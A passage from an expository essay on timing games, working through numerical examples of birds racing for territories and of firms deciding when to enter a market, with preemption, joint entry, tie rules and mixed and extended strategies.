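The limit is three days in this example. Wang and colleagues use the same strengths and risk in their example, but they put β₂ outside the square root, which raises the limit to five days. At D = 5, the weaker bird in their version would arrive three days early for a payoff of 2.75, although it could get 4 by arriving alone and on time.

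The stronger bird comes k* days early if k*²/β₁ is at most D when the weaker bird follows, or at most D − r/2 when it doesn't. Otherwise the stronger bird arrives on time and the weaker bird comes one day early.

As D grows beyond 3, the order of arrival keeps switching. The weaker bird comes first until D reaches 4.56, and the stronger bird then comes first until 5.25. At that point, a lead of four days no longer deters the weaker bird. The stronger bird would lose another 2 by extending its lead to five days, so it lets the weaker bird come first until D reaches 6.56. The order keeps switching until D is about 15.2, above which the stronger bird always comes first. Wang and colleagues prove that, for any strengths and risk, the stronger bird always comes first once the territories differ enough.

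### Why choosing first hurts

At D = 4, the stronger bird gets 5 and the weaker bird gets 8.75. The stronger bird has lower costs and wins ties, but it gets the worse territory because it has to choose first.

Once the stronger bird announces its date, the weaker bird knows which date it has to beat. If that date is t_o, the weaker bird can beat it while losing only 0.25. To prevent this, the stronger bird would have to announce a date so early that the weaker bird no longer wants to beat it. The stronger bird would then lose 3.56 plus the benefit of company.

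The bird that chooses second gets the better territory, so the payoffs would reverse if the weaker bird had to choose first. The stronger bird wins ties, so it would only need to match its rival's date. To deter it, the weaker bird would have to arrive five days early, which would reduce its own payoff to 1.75. Both birds would therefore arrive on time, and the weaker would get 5 and the stronger 9.

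In the basic game, the stronger bird also preferred to choose second, but the only disadvantage of choosing first was having to arrive early. Here, choosing first can also make it lose first place, because it may prefer arriving second and having company to arriving first and spending a long time alone.

### A best reply that does not exist

Now suppose D is still 4 but the birds can arrive at any moment. To deter its rival, the stronger bird would have to arrive 4.47 days early and would get 3.56. If it arrives on time, it gets 5 even if the weaker bird arrives first, so it announces t_o.

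The weaker bird wants to arrive just before t_o. If it arrives an hour early, its payoff is about 0.0004 below 9, and the gap shrinks as it arrives closer to t_o. The payoff never reaches 9, because at t_o the tie rule gives the better territory to the stronger bird. There is no last date before t_o, so the weaker bird has no best reply.

Choosing at random doesn't help, since the weaker bird could improve on any lottery over dates before t_o by moving all of them closer to t_o. Announcing a different date doesn't help the stronger bird either. Any lead short enough for the weaker bird to beat creates the same problem, and a longer one gives the stronger bird less than 5.

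The simpler models have the same gap, but off the path of play. In the basic game with territories worth 10 and 6, the stronger bird comes four days early, and the weaker bird's best reply is to arrive on time. If the stronger bird announced three days instead, the weaker bird would want to come just before it and would have no best reply. Subgame perfection requires a best reply after every announcement, so strictly speaking the basic game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium.

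Wang's research page, *Modeling the formation of groups using Game Theory*, reports that the 2023 model always has a pure subgame-perfect equilibrium. This is exactly true when D is at most r/2. For larger D, it is true only if "just before" counts as a date. This gap does not affect the outcome there, because however we fill it, the stronger bird comes second if it arrives too late and still does best by arriving at the tipping point. In the window model at D = 4, the gap lies on the path of play and does affect the outcome.

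General existence theorems don't cover these games. He and Sun (2015), in *Dynamic Games with Almost Perfect Information*, recount that Selten proved in 1965 that every game with finitely many actions and stages has a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Later authors proved that pure equilibria exist in games with a continuum of actions if one player moves at a time, everyone sees all earlier moves and there are no chance moves. But those results require payoffs to change continuously with the players' actions. The flocking game fails this condition because the weaker bird's payoff falls by D as soon as its arrival date is no longer earlier than its rival's.

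Restricting arrivals to whole days is one repair. No bird would gain by arriving on a day far from t_o, so each bird has in effect a finite list of dates, and Selten's result applies. But the restriction can change the equilibrium. At D = 5, the stronger bird comes four days early if birds must choose whole days. If they could choose by the hour, it would have to come almost five days early, because the weaker bird could overtake it by an hour instead of a day. The stronger bird would then do better to arrive on time, and the weaker bird would come an hour early. The order of arrival in the whole-day game therefore switches partly because of the size of the step. Wang and colleagues make the step as long as the period within which two birds count as a flock, but the biology doesn't require the two to be equal.

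Making the steps smaller doesn't lead to an equilibrium of the original game. As the steps shrink from an hour to a minute to a second, the weaker bird still comes one step early, and the two arrival dates move towards t_o. But when both birds arrive exactly at t_o, the stronger bird takes the better territory and the weaker bird would rather have come earlier. Olszewski and Siegel (2023), in *Equilibrium existence in games with ties*, warn that, in general, equilibria of finite approximations may not converge to an equilibrium of the original game, even when one exists.

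A second repair, proposed by Simon and Zame (1990) in *Discontinuous Games and Endogenous Sharing Rules*, is to treat the rule for sharing the prize at a tie as part of the solution instead of fixing it in advance. In their example, two psychologists choose offices along a highway four units long. One must locate in California, which covers the first three units, and the other in Oregon, which covers the last. Each serves the customers nearest to their office. If the Oregonian is at the border, the Californian gets more customers by moving closer to it, and almost 3 just short of it. But if both are exactly at the border, they split the customers equally and the Californian gets only 2, so the Californian has no best location. If a tie at the border instead gives each psychologist the customers in their own state, the border is the best location for both.

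In the window model at D = 4, the corresponding change is to give the weaker bird the better territory in a tie. Both birds then arrive on time, and the weaker bird gets 9 while the stronger gets 5. The weaker bird no longer needs to look for a last moment before t_o.

This rule would not suit the 2023 model, where a tie also creates the flock. At D = 0.2, the weaker bird would match its rival's date, share the risk and take the better territory, which would reverse the original outcome. Bich and Laraki (2017), in *On the existence of approximate equilibria and sharing rule solutions*, give the condition that excludes such a change. The payoffs at a tie must be limits of payoffs available at nearby dates, or averages of such limits. In the 2023 model, no nearby pair of dates gives the weaker bird both the better territory and company.

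The third repair keeps the rules but requires only an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a very small amount by changing plans. At D = 4, the stronger bird arrives on time and the weaker bird comes, say, a minute earlier. The weaker bird would gain only a negligible amount by waiting another thirty seconds. This seems the most natural reading for birds, which can't time their journeys to the second. It also predicts the same payoffs as the second repair. This agreement is general, since Bich and Laraki prove that every approximate equilibrium is also an equilibrium under some suitable tie rule.

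The table compares the three versions of the game. Where the window model has no exact equilibrium, it gives the approximate one.

| D | Company only at the same moment | Company within a day, any moment | Company within a day, whole days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Both on time | Stronger 0.9 days early, weaker on time | Both on time |
| 0.5 | Both on time | Stronger 1.5 days early, weaker 0.5 | Stronger 1 day early, weaker on time |
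| 1.9 | Stronger 2.8 days early, weaker on time | Weaker just before t_o, stronger on time | Stronger 2 days early, weaker 1 |
| 4 | Stronger 4 days early, weaker on time | Weaker just before t_o, stronger on time | Weaker 1 day early, stronger on time |
| 5 | Stronger 4.5 days early, weaker on time | Weaker just before t_o, stronger on time | Stronger 4 days early, weaker on time |
| 20 | Stronger 8.9 days early, weaker on time | Stronger 9.2 days early, weaker on time | Stronger 9 days early, weaker on time |

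The versions of the model nearly agree when the difference between prizes is large. When the difference is moderate, even the order of arrival depends on what counts as travelling together and how precisely the birds can time their arrival. A field study that found weaker birds arriving first would therefore not refute the model, and one that found stronger birds arriving first would only weakly support it.

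### When two equilibria exist

Backward induction gives a single equilibrium if each bird has one best choice at every point. Two equilibria can exist only if a bird is indifferent between two choices, which happens on the boundaries between regions.

At D = 41/9 (about 4.56), for instance, the stronger bird gets 5 whether it comes four days early or arrives on time and lets its rival win, and both outcomes are equilibria. If D is slightly smaller, only the on-time outcome remains an equilibrium, and if D is slightly larger, only the early one does.

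The weaker bird can also be the indifferent one. If the stronger bird comes three days early, the weaker bird gets 4 whether it follows a day later or arrives on time alone. If D is between 2 and 3, the stronger bird's choice depends on which of these it expects. If it expects the weaker bird to follow, it comes three days early, because doing so gives it 3 + D, which is more than 5. If it expects the weaker bird to arrive on time alone, coming three days early would give it only 2 + D, so it arrives on time and lets the weaker bird come first. Wang and colleagues count only the first outcome, which means they assume that an indifferent follower does what suits its rival.

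This pair of equilibria exists over a range of D, but only because r = 2 and β₂ = 4 happen to make the two replies equally good. If r were 2.1, the weaker bird would always follow, and if r were 1.9, it would always arrive on time, so either change would leave a single equilibrium. But when neither rival has to commit first, several equilibria can exist over whole regions of parameter values.

### Choosing a route as well

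Wang and Liu's 2025 model returns to the strict definition of a flock and adds a choice of route, so two birds travel together only if they arrive at the same moment by the same route. A route of difficulty δ has a fixed cost of cδ and a risk of r/δ. As before, travelling together halves the risk.

A bird in a flock has less reason to take a harder route for safety, because company has already reduced its risk. Suppose the easy route has difficulty 1, the hard route has difficulty 2, and c is 0.75 for both birds. For a lone bird, the total penalty is 2.75 on the easy route and 2.5 on the hard one, so it takes the hard route. In a flock, each bird's total penalty is 1.75 on the easy route and 2 on the hard one, so the flock takes the easy route.

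Adding a route can make the birds race rather than travel together. With only the easy route, they travel together if D is at most 1. With both routes open, they travel together only if D is at most 0.75, because a bird that leaves the flock can use the hard route, which makes overtaking more attractive.

If D is 0.9, the extra route lowers the birds' payoffs from 5.15 and 4.25 to 3.6 and 3.5. Without it they arrive together on time, but with it the stronger bird has to come 1.9 days early and both travel alone on the hard route.

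Wang and Liu show that, if the birds break ties between equally good routes in the same way, only two routes can appear in equilibrium, however many exist. One is the best route for a lone bird and the other is the best for a flock.

So far, a route's fixed cost has been the same for both birds. If it is higher for the weaker bird, they may choose different routes. Let c be 0.5 for the stronger bird and 1.5 for the weaker one. Travelling alone, the stronger bird loses 2.5 on the easy route and 2 on the hard one, and the weaker bird loses 3.5 and 4. With D = 4, the stronger bird comes four days early by the hard route, and the weaker bird arrives on time by the easy one.

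Wang and Liu also describe a third possibility besides cooperation and competition, which they call neutrality, in which the birds arrive at the same time by different routes. An argument from earlier in their paper rules this out. A weaker bird that arrives at the same time by a different route has no company to lose, so it could arrive a moment earlier and take the better territory. Wang and Liu use this argument for birds with equal fixed costs, but it also holds when the costs differ. Of the two new outcomes, only the one with different routes and different dates remains possible.

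The field observations that Wang and Liu cite show differences in both route and arrival time. In spring, young males tend to take longer, less direct routes and stop more often, while adult males fly more directly and try to arrive early. The adults' early arrival matches the model's prediction for the stronger bird, but their choice of route is more difficult to reconcile with the model. It predicts that the stronger bird will take the harder and safer route, and Wang and Liu suggest that longer routes are often harder and safer. The observations fit the model only if the direct route is the harder one.

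## Two rivals who can each move at any time

In the bird games, one player fixed its date before the other chose. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, let two identical firms move at any time. They found that the leader ends up no better off than the follower, a result economists call rent equalization. They also found that the firms can sometimes avoid the race.

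### A cost that falls with time

A firm that enters later pays less, for instance because the machines it needs get cheaper. In the examples below, dates are in years and entry at date t costs 100e^(−0.1t). The discount rate is 0.1, so a payment due in a year counts for about 10% less than the same payment today. Valued at date 0, the cost of entering at date t is therefore

c(t) = 100e^(−0.2t).

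Suppose two firms can enter a new market. Each earns nothing until it enters, 10 a year while it is alone in the market, and 4 a year once both are in. A firm that enters can't leave. Each firm sees its rival's entry immediately and can respond immediately.

Backward induction starts with the follower. Once the leader is in, the follower has nobody left to race, so it only has to weigh the profit it loses by waiting against the cost it saves. Waiting loses it 4 a year. It saves 20% of the entry cost a year, half because the cost is falling and half because the firm pays later. The follower enters when the two are equal:

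20e^(−0.1t) = 4, so t = 16.09.

When the follower enters, its future profits are worth 8 and its entry cost is 4, both valued at date 0, so its payoff is 4. The payoff is the same however early the leader entered, because the follower earns nothing until it enters.

The leader can now work out what it would get by entering at any date before 16.09. It earns 10 a year until the follower arrives and 4 a year afterwards. The three payoffs are

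L(t) = 100e^(−0.1t) − 100e^(−0.2t) − 12,

F(t) = 4,

M(t) = 40e^(−0.1t) − 100e^(−0.2t).

| Date of first entry | Leader, L | Follower, F | Both at once, M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −12 | 4 | −60 |
| 2.23 | 4 | 4 | −32 |
| 4 | 10.1 | 4 | −18.1 |
| 6.93 | 13 | 4 | −5 |
| 10 | 11.3 | 4 | 1.2 |
| 16.09 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

After 16.09 the three payoffs are the same, because a follower would enter as soon as the leader did.

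### Why neither firm waits

A leader safe from preemption would enter at 6.93 and get 13. A firm with no rival would choose the same date, so 6.93 corresponds to the birds' cost-minimising date, t_o.

But if one firm plans to enter at 6.93, the other can enter a day earlier and get almost 13 instead of 4. Each firm has the same reason to enter before the other at every earlier date when L is higher than F, so the planned entry date moves back to 2.23, the preemption date. Before 2.23 a firm would rather be the follower, so neither tries to enter earlier.

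In equilibrium one firm enters at 2.23, the other enters at 16.09, and each gets 4. The leader can't gain by entering earlier, because L is then below 4. It can't gain by waiting either, since its rival would take the lead at once and leave it with the follower's 4. Hoppe notes that each firm is the leader with probability one half. A separate problem is how identical firms avoid entering together at 2.23, which would cost each of them 32.

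The leader has the market to itself for almost 14 years but gets no more than the follower. Compared with entering at 6.93, it gains 4.7 years of profit, worth 30, but pays 64 to enter instead of 25. This net loss of 9 equals what a leader safe from preemption would have earned above the follower's payoff. The race still leaves some profit, because no firm would pay so much to lead that it ended up with less than the follower.

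Payoffs are also equal in Kokko's game when the two birds are equally strong. For identical players, the tipping point and the preemption date coincide, so the fixed order of choice doesn't affect payoffs. Fudenberg and Tirole show that payoffs need not be equal in markets with more than two firms. *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (2015) studies similar races in which the value of investing changes randomly.

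### Dates fixed in advance

Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, instead assumed that both firms commit to their dates at the start. Under this assumption, one firm in the new market commits to date 6.93 and gets 13, and the other commits to date 16.09 and gets 4.

The second firm has no reason to enter just before 6.93, because its rival will enter at 6.93 regardless. If it did, both firms would be in the market while entry was still expensive, and each would get about −5. In Fudenberg and Tirole's game, a firm whose rival enters first changes its plan and waits until 16.09. Its rival has the market to itself for about nine years and gets almost 13.

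The leader in Reinganum's model therefore depends on being able to commit to its entry time. Without commitment, a threat to enter at 6.93 whatever the rival does is not credible, because a firm whose rival has already entered gets −5 by carrying out the threat and 4 by waiting.

Milliou and Petrakis (2009), in *Timing of Technology Adoption and Product Market Competition*, compare the two games for firms that sell related products. The follower adopts at the same date in both games, but the leader's date differs. Milliou and Petrakis think commitment is reasonable if changing a plan is prohibitively expensive, or if firms learn of each other's adoption only after a very long delay. Steg (2024), in *Strategic Irreversible Investment*, considers commitment unsatisfactory for many applications because firms must follow their initial plans even when those plans are no longer best.

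Racing can hurt the leader without hurting society. In Milliou and Petrakis's model, a leader that can commit always adopts later than would be best for firms and customers together, because it doesn't receive the full benefit of adopting. Preemption brings the first adoption forward, and in their simulations this adoption comes too early for society when the two products are close substitutes.

### Waiting together

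Now take a mature market, in which both firms already sell an older product. Each earns 6 a year before either enters with the new one. If one firm enters alone, it earns 9 and its rival's profit falls to 2. Once both have entered, each earns 8. The entry cost and the discount rate are unchanged.

The follower now gains 6 a year by entering, so it enters when 20e^(−0.1t) = 6, at 12.04. For a first entry before that date,

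L(t) = 57 + 30e^(−0.1t) − 100e^(−0.2t),

F(t) = 69 − 40e^(−0.1t),

M(t) = 60 + 20e^(−0.1t) − 100e^(−0.2t).

| Date of first entry | Leader, L | Follower, F | Both at once, M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38.4 | 44.7 | 35.3 |
| 9.16 | 53 | 53 | 52 |
| 11 | 55.9 | 55.7 | 55.6 |
| 12.04 | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| 18 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 60.6 |
| 23.03 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| 30 | 60.7 | 60.7 | 60.7 |

The preemption date is 9.16. In the preemption equilibrium, one firm enters then, the other follows at 12.04, and each gets 53.

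But the firms can also enter together at 23.03 and get 61 each. Suppose each plans to stay out until that date unless its rival enters first. A firm that breaks the plan before 12.04 gets less than 57. If it breaks the plan after 12.04, its rival follows at once, so it only brings the joint entry forward to a less profitable date. Neither firm gains by breaking the plan, so they can keep to it without a binding agreement.

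Joint entry at any other date from 12.04 to 23.03 is also an equilibrium, with a payoff between 57 and 61. The best joint date is late because joint entry raises each firm's profit by only 2 a year, from 6 to 8, so the firms do best to wait until the yearly saving from delay has fallen to 2.

Joint entry at a late date T is an equilibrium if each firm's payoff from it, M(T), is at least as large as L(t), the payoff from entering alone at t, for every t before T. In the new market, a firm gets at most 4 from joint entry but would get 13 by entering alone at t = 6.93, so late joint entry is not an equilibrium.

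Smirnov and Wait (2013), in *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, find a similar rule for payoff curves of almost any shape. The equilibria with equal payoffs lie where L meets F and L is at its highest level so far. They include Fudenberg and Tirole's joint-entry equilibria among these.

A leader has less to gain if its rival will respond quickly. The follower stays out for almost 14 years after the preemption date in the new market, but for less than three in the mature market, because there the leader's entry cuts the follower's profit from 6 to 2. In *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology*, Hendricks (1992) also links joint entry to short response times. In Milliou and Petrakis's simulations, joint adoption is always an equilibrium if the new technology reduces costs only slightly. If the reduction is moderate, joint adoption is an equilibrium only when the two products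 are different enough.

A benefit from having company can also favour joint entry, as it did for the birds. Mason and Weeds (2000), in *Networks, Options and Preemption*, study a technology that is worth more to each firm when both use it. This benefit encourages joint adoption, but the firms still sometimes adopt one after the other when they would do better together by adopting at the same time. They never adopt at the same time when adopting one after the other would be better for them together.

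### Does the first entrant gain more than the second?

Fudenberg and Tirole assume that the first entrant's yearly profit rises by more than the second entrant's. This holds in the new market, where the gains are 10 and 4, but not in the mature market, where they are 3 and 6.

A contested market with more to gain from leading satisfies the assumption and still has both kinds of equilibrium. Suppose each firm earns 6 before anyone enters, 3 if only its rival is in, 12 if it is in alone and 8 if both are in. Entering first then raises a firm's earnings by 6, and entering second raises them by 5. The table gives the outcomes for all three markets, with two dates joined by "and" where the firms enter one after the other.

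| Market | Preemption | Dates fixed in advance | Late joint entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 2.23 and 16.09; 4 each | 6.93 and 16.09; 13 and 4 | Not an equilibrium |
| Mature | 9.16 and 12.04; 53 each | Together, from 12.04 to 18.97; 57 to 60.75 each | From 12.04 to 23.03; 57 to 61 each |
| Contested | 4.31 and 13.86; 46.75 each | 12.04 and 13.86; 59 and 57.25 | From 14.21 to 23.03; 59 to 61 each |

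In the contested market, joint entry at 13.86 would yield 58.75. This is not an equilibrium, because a firm could get 59 by entering alone at 12.04. Joint entry is an equilibrium only from 14.21 onward, when it yields at least 59.

In the mature market, firms with fixed dates enter together. If one firm has committed to date 15, for example, the other would lose by entering earlier or later. Reinganum, by contrast, found that firms with fixed dates must adopt one after the other, a result that Fudenberg and Tirole contrast with their own late joint adoption. Milliou and Petrakis, who credit the point to an earlier paper by Quirmbach, explain that firms adopt at different dates because the second adopter gains less than the first and the cost of adoption falls over time, not because of strategic behaviour.

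In the contested market, firms that can react to each other may do better than firms that can't. Joint entry at 23.03 gives each firm 61, more than the leader gets when entry dates are fixed. But if the firms race, both do worse than either would with fixed dates.

### Which equilibrium should we expect?

Both firms prefer the late equilibrium, and neither has to trust the other to act against its own interest. Smirnov and Wait report that Fudenberg and Tirole considered an equilibrium that is better for both firms a natural focal point, an outcome that players expect each other to choose. However, Milliou and Petrakis find that, when the cost reduction is not too large, joint adoption comes later than is best for society.

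Even if both firms prefer the late equilibrium, they may not reach it if each fears that the other will race. Suppose neither firm has entered the contested market by date 10. A firm gets 58.5 by entering immediately. If it waits, it gets 55.2 if its rival enters a moment later and 61 if both hold out until 23.03. Waiting is better only if the firm thinks the probability that its rival will hold out is above 57%.

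In the mature market, the same calculation never gives a required probability above 5%. The leader's payoff exceeds the follower's by at most 0.25, and at the preemption date both are 53. A firm that waits and is beaten therefore loses very little, so two firms that understood these payoffs would have little reason to race.

*On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time* (Steg 2016) gives an argument against late joint entry. It lets firms enter only on set dates, such as once a day, so a firm can't respond to its rival until the next date. Suppose both firms in the contested market plan to enter at 23.03. A firm that enters a day early earns at a rate of 12 a year instead of 6 for that day, while its entry cost rises at a rate of only 2 a year. It gains, so its rival would want to enter a day before that. The joint date keeps moving earlier until about 13.86, when joint entry pays 58.75.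 Entering alone a little before then pays up to 59, so the firms begin to race.

Steg proves that, under Fudenberg and Tirole's assumptions, each time grid has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium in which both firms use the same strategy. As the grid becomes finer, the outcome of this equilibrium approaches the preemption outcome. Late joint entry is an equilibrium outcome in continuous time only because a rival responds without delay.

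This objection is weaker than it looks. A firm in the contested market that entered a day before date 23.03 would gain about 0.001, valued at date 0, while the race costs each firm about 14. Late joint entry is therefore still an approximate equilibrium on a daily grid, and Steg notes that the gain from breaking the plan vanishes as the grid becomes finer. Firms could keep to the plan if they ignored such small gains, but not if they expected each other to pursue every gain.

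In the mature market, the grid leads to late entry instead. Steg's proof doesn't apply there, because the first entrant gains less than the second. Once the firms reach 12.04, each can get about 57 by entering. Suppose the last grid date before then is 11. If the rival enters at 11, a firm gets 55.7 by waiting and 55.6 by entering too. If the rival waits, the firm gets 55.9 by entering and about 57 or more by waiting, so it should wait whatever its rival does. The same reasoning works backward through every earlier date and rules out the preemption equilibrium.

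On a fine grid, the latest joint entry date is somewhat earlier. A firm that enters a day early earns at a rate of 9 instead of 6, and this extra 3 a year exceeds the extra entry cost only after 18.97. Joint entry at any date from 12.04 to about 18.97 is therefore still an equilibrium, with payoffs up to 60.75. The preemption equilibrium at 9.16 exists in continuous time only because there is no last moment before 12.04 from which backward induction could start.

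The case for the late equilibrium is strong in the mature market, because a firm risks little by waiting and backward induction on a grid leads to the same outcome. In the contested market, the arguments conflict, and the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other.

Steg also finds equilibria between these two. In them, from some date after the preemption date, each firm may enter at any moment with a small probability, and if neither does, they enter together late. The risk of being beaten exactly offsets what a firm would gain by waiting. In the contested market, such equilibria can give the firms any payoff between 46.75 and 59.

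Firms that invest in many small steps face a similar choice. In Steg's 2024 model, two firms can add capacity in any amount at any time. If they follow simple investment rules, they fall into what he calls a "preemption trap", in which new investment is worth no more than it costs. They can do better with rules that depend on both firms' current capacity. Each firm then has less reason to invest too early, because it knows that any extra investment will lead its rival to invest more. These responses are credible, but they preserve only part of the value of waiting.

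Hendricks shows that small changes to the assumptions can overturn either outcome. If each firm even slightly doubts that its rival is able to go first, the firms in a market like the new one enter later than the preemption date. If the new technology has a small chance of failing, it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms to enter at the best joint date. Depending on the technology, a firm would rather enter just before its rival or let the rival go first and see whether the technology works.

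## What happens when both move at the same instant

Each of two identical firms is willing to enter the new market on the preemption date, but if both do, each loses 32. The rules of the game don't determine which firm enters first, so something else has to prevent them from entering at the same time.

Suppose the payoffs are fixed, and a player gets 5 by moving first (L), 3 by moving second (F) and 1 if both move together (M). A player should wait if its rival is about to move, because 3 is better than 1, and should move and take the 5 if its rival is about to wait. Without randomness, then, one player must move and the other must wait. Both would rather be the one that moves, and identical players have no basis for deciding which one it will be. If they are to behave alike, each has to choose at random whether to move.

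### Mixing on a grid of short periods

We can divide time into periods so short that the payoffs hardly change from one to the next. In each period the players decide simultaneously, and each moves with probability a. If neither moves, they face the same choice in the next period.

A player will randomise only if moving and waiting are worth the same. One that always waits ends up as the follower, because its rival will move sooner or later, so waiting is worth F. Moving yields L if the rival waits and M if the rival moves too. The two options are therefore equal when

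(1 − a)L + aM = F, which gives a = (L − F)/(L − M).

Huisman, Kort and colleagues (2004), in *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty*, use this formula to work out how often the players collide. In any one period, both move with probability a² and exactly one moves with probability 2a(1 − a). Periods in which nobody moves only postpone the result, so the race ends in a collision with probability

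a²/(a² + 2a(1 − a)) = a/(2 − a).

Each player leads with probability (1 − a)/(2 − a).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, a is one half. Each player is then equally likely to lead, follow or collide, so the expected payoff is (5 + 3 + 1)/3 = 3, which equals F. The chance that both players are still waiting after ten periods is less than one in a million.

If one player led and the other followed, they would average 4. The risk of a collision lowers each player's expected payoff to 3, the same as following, and changing the payoff for colliding or leading doesn't alter this. If a collision were worth −5 instead of 1, the players would move with a probability of only 0.2 per period and collide in one race out of nine, but they would still expect 3. If leading were worth 9 instead of 5, they would move with probability 0.75, collide in 60% of races, and again expect 3. Each would lead in only a fifth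 of races because both would be moving more aggressively.

Riedel and Steg (2014), in *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games*, call the chance of a collision the price of preemption. Firms that can race from the start lose value by entering early to be first, while firms that begin when L is already above F lose value because they sometimes collide.

### Why collisions vanish at the preemption date

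The table applies the formulas to the new market when both firms are still outside on a given date. Their expected payoff is 4 in every row.

| Date | Probability of entering in each period | Chance of a collision | Chance that a given firm leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23 (preemption date) | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| One month later | 0.011 | 0.6% | 49.7% |
| 4 | 0.22 | 12% | 44% |
| 6.93 | 0.5 | 33% | 33% |
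| 10 | 0.72 | 56% | 22% |

Firms would reach the later dates only by mistake or if something had kept them out, such as a regulator that didn't open the market until date 4. Otherwise, the first firm enters at date 2.23, where L equals F and a is zero.

The first row gives the limit as the entry probability a approaches zero. If a were exactly zero, neither firm would ever enter. When a is tiny, neither firm enters in most periods, and both enter together far less often than one enters alone. On a very fine grid, there are enough periods for one firm to enter almost immediately after 2.23, and each firm is equally likely to be the one that does.

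### Would a coin toss do as well?

Some models of investment avoid collisions by assuming that if both firms try to invest at once, a coin toss decides which of them leads. This changes M to (L + F)/2, or 4 in the example with payoffs of 5, 3 and 1. Since 4 is more than the follower's 3, both players try to move at once, and they average 4 instead of 3.

The assumption about simultaneous moves can have a large effect on a firm's estimated value. In an example from Huisman and colleagues, two firms can each invest 100 in a market with fluctuating demand, which is already above the level at which the race begins. A firm is worth 39.05 if it leads (L), 27.95 if it follows (F) and 14.29 if both invest at once (M). If the firms use mixed strategies, they invest at the same time about 29% of the time, and each is worth 27.95. If a coin toss decides which firm leads, each is worth 33.5, about a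 fifth more.

Huisman and colleagues object that there is nobody to toss the coin. The firms could try to agree on their roles, but neither would accept the follower's lower payoff. The leader could offer to compensate the follower, but would have no reason to pay after investing. If the firms could make binding agreements, they would not need to race, and the leader could wait for its best date.

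A coin toss is reasonable in some settings. Huisman and colleagues describe two firms that plan to announce products at the same computer fair. If one press conference happens to come first, the other firm hears the news and can postpone its launch, but if both begin at the same hour, neither firm can react in time. Whether to assume a coin toss or allow for a collision therefore depends on whether a firm can see its rival's move in time to stop its own. *Symmetric equilibrium strategies in game theoretic real option models* (2012) warns that it is often wrong to set the probability of a collision to zero. *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* uses a different simplification, giving each firm the follower's payoff when both try to invest, which matches the expected payoff from mixing.

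Mixing doesn't require managers to decide at random. Huisman and colleagues cite a 1973 result by John Harsanyi. If each firm's payoffs differ slightly in ways that only it knows, each can follow a definite rule, such as investing when its own costs are low, and its behaviour will look random to its rival.

### Why ordinary strategies lose the limit

In continuous time, an ordinary mixed strategy is a probability distribution over dates. It gives the chance that the player will have moved by each date, provided the rival hasn't moved first.

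Suppose a player moves with probability one half in every period. In the limit as the periods shrink to zero, the player moves at the first instant with certainty. If both players do that, they always collide and get 1, although their expected payoff was 3 at every positive period length. A player that moves with probability 0.2 per period has the same limit, even though two such players would collide much less often. The limits are the same because the distribution over dates doesn't preserve the order of moves within an instant.

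No other distribution solves the problem if both players must use the same one. If each moves at the first instant with positive probability, a player does better by waiting a moment, because it gets 3 instead of 1 if its rival moves then, and can still get almost 5 if its rival doesn't. If neither ever moves at the first instant, a player can get 5 for certain by moving then, so both will want to.

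A firm is willing to enter at the preemption date, 2.23, only if it gains nothing by waiting slightly longer. Because L is rising, it would gain by waiting unless its rival were likely enough to enter first. But just after 2.23, L is barely above F, so the firm loses very little if the rival enters first, and the rival would have to be extremely likely to enter to make waiting unattractive. Steg gives the minimum rate of entry as L′(t)/(L(t) − F(t)), where L′(t) is the speed at which L rises.

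In the new market, this rate is roughly one divided by the time since the preemption date. A rival still outside one hour after that date would have about a 50% chance of entering in the next hour. It would have the same chance between half an hour and an hour, between 15 and 30 minutes, and so on. Infinitely many such intervals lie between the preemption date and any later moment, so the rival would have to enter at 2.23 with certainty. The first firm would then lose 32 by entering too.

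### Extended strategies

Fudenberg and Tirole solved the problem by adding a second part to each strategy. Besides a distribution over dates, a player chooses an intensity for each date. If both players are ready to move at the same instant, they play repeated rounds, which take no time, until at least one of them moves. A player's intensity is the probability that they move in each round.

*Quick or Persistent?* (2015) compares this to an endlessly repeated game of "grab the dollar". Either of two players can grab a dollar. A player who grabs it alone keeps it, but if both grab at once, each pays a one-dollar fine. L is 1, F is 0 and M is −1, so each player grabs with probability one half in every round and expects to gain nothing.

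If the players' intensities are x and y, the first player leads with probability x(1 − y)/(x + y − xy), and they collide with probability xy/(x + y − xy). At the preemption date both intensities are zero, so both formulas give 0/0. Fudenberg and Tirole therefore required the intensities to change smoothly and used their values immediately afterwards. If the firms are identical, each then has a one-half chance of leading.

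The intensities after 2.23 matter even though the firms never expect to use them. A firm enters at 2.23 because its rival would otherwise enter immediately. Riedel and Steg found that several applied papers had left out this threat and described the follower as planning to enter at its own later date. If the follower did that, the leader could safely wait for its best date, as in Reinganum's model.

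Riedel and Steg also extended the method to payoffs that change randomly. A firm might plan to enter when demand first reaches a certain level, and subgame perfection requires a plan for what to do if demand gets there and nobody enters. Nobody knows in advance when demand will reach that level, and the chance that it does so at any particular instant may be zero, so plans for fixed dates aren't enough. They therefore let a subgame begin at any moment that the players can recognise when it arrives, and they require a player's plans for different subgames to be consistent.

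A subgame-perfect equilibrium provably exists if the leader's payoff tends to rise and the payoffs don't jump. In this equilibrium, nobody moves until both players prefer leading to following, and then the game ends at once. If payoffs can jump, the first move may come earlier. In one example, a firm with inferior technology may catch up with its rival at any moment, which would start a race. In every equilibrium of that example, one of the firms invests before that can happen.

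The method also works when players have different payoffs. Riedel and Steg let an American and a European play grab the dollar, with an exchange rate that determines what the dollar is worth to the European. Suppose it is worth 3. The American must then grab with probability 3/4 to keep the European indifferent, while the European still grabs with probability 1/2. The American wins the dollar three times in seven and the European once in seven, even though the European values it more. This happens because each player's probabilities in a mixed equilibrium depend on the other's payoffs.

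A first-mover advantage doesn't always force the players to race. Steg (2018), in *Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games*, studies games in which moving together is never better than leading or following. The paper shows that if the players have equal payoffs in every subgame, neither can expect more than the lower of L and F would yield at the best possible stopping time. They must race whenever L exceeds this limit. In the new market, the lower of the two payoffs never exceeds 4, so the firms must race once L passes 4. In the contested market, the limit is the payoff from late joint entry, which L never exceeds, so the firms can wait.

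### Are extended strategies an artificial device?

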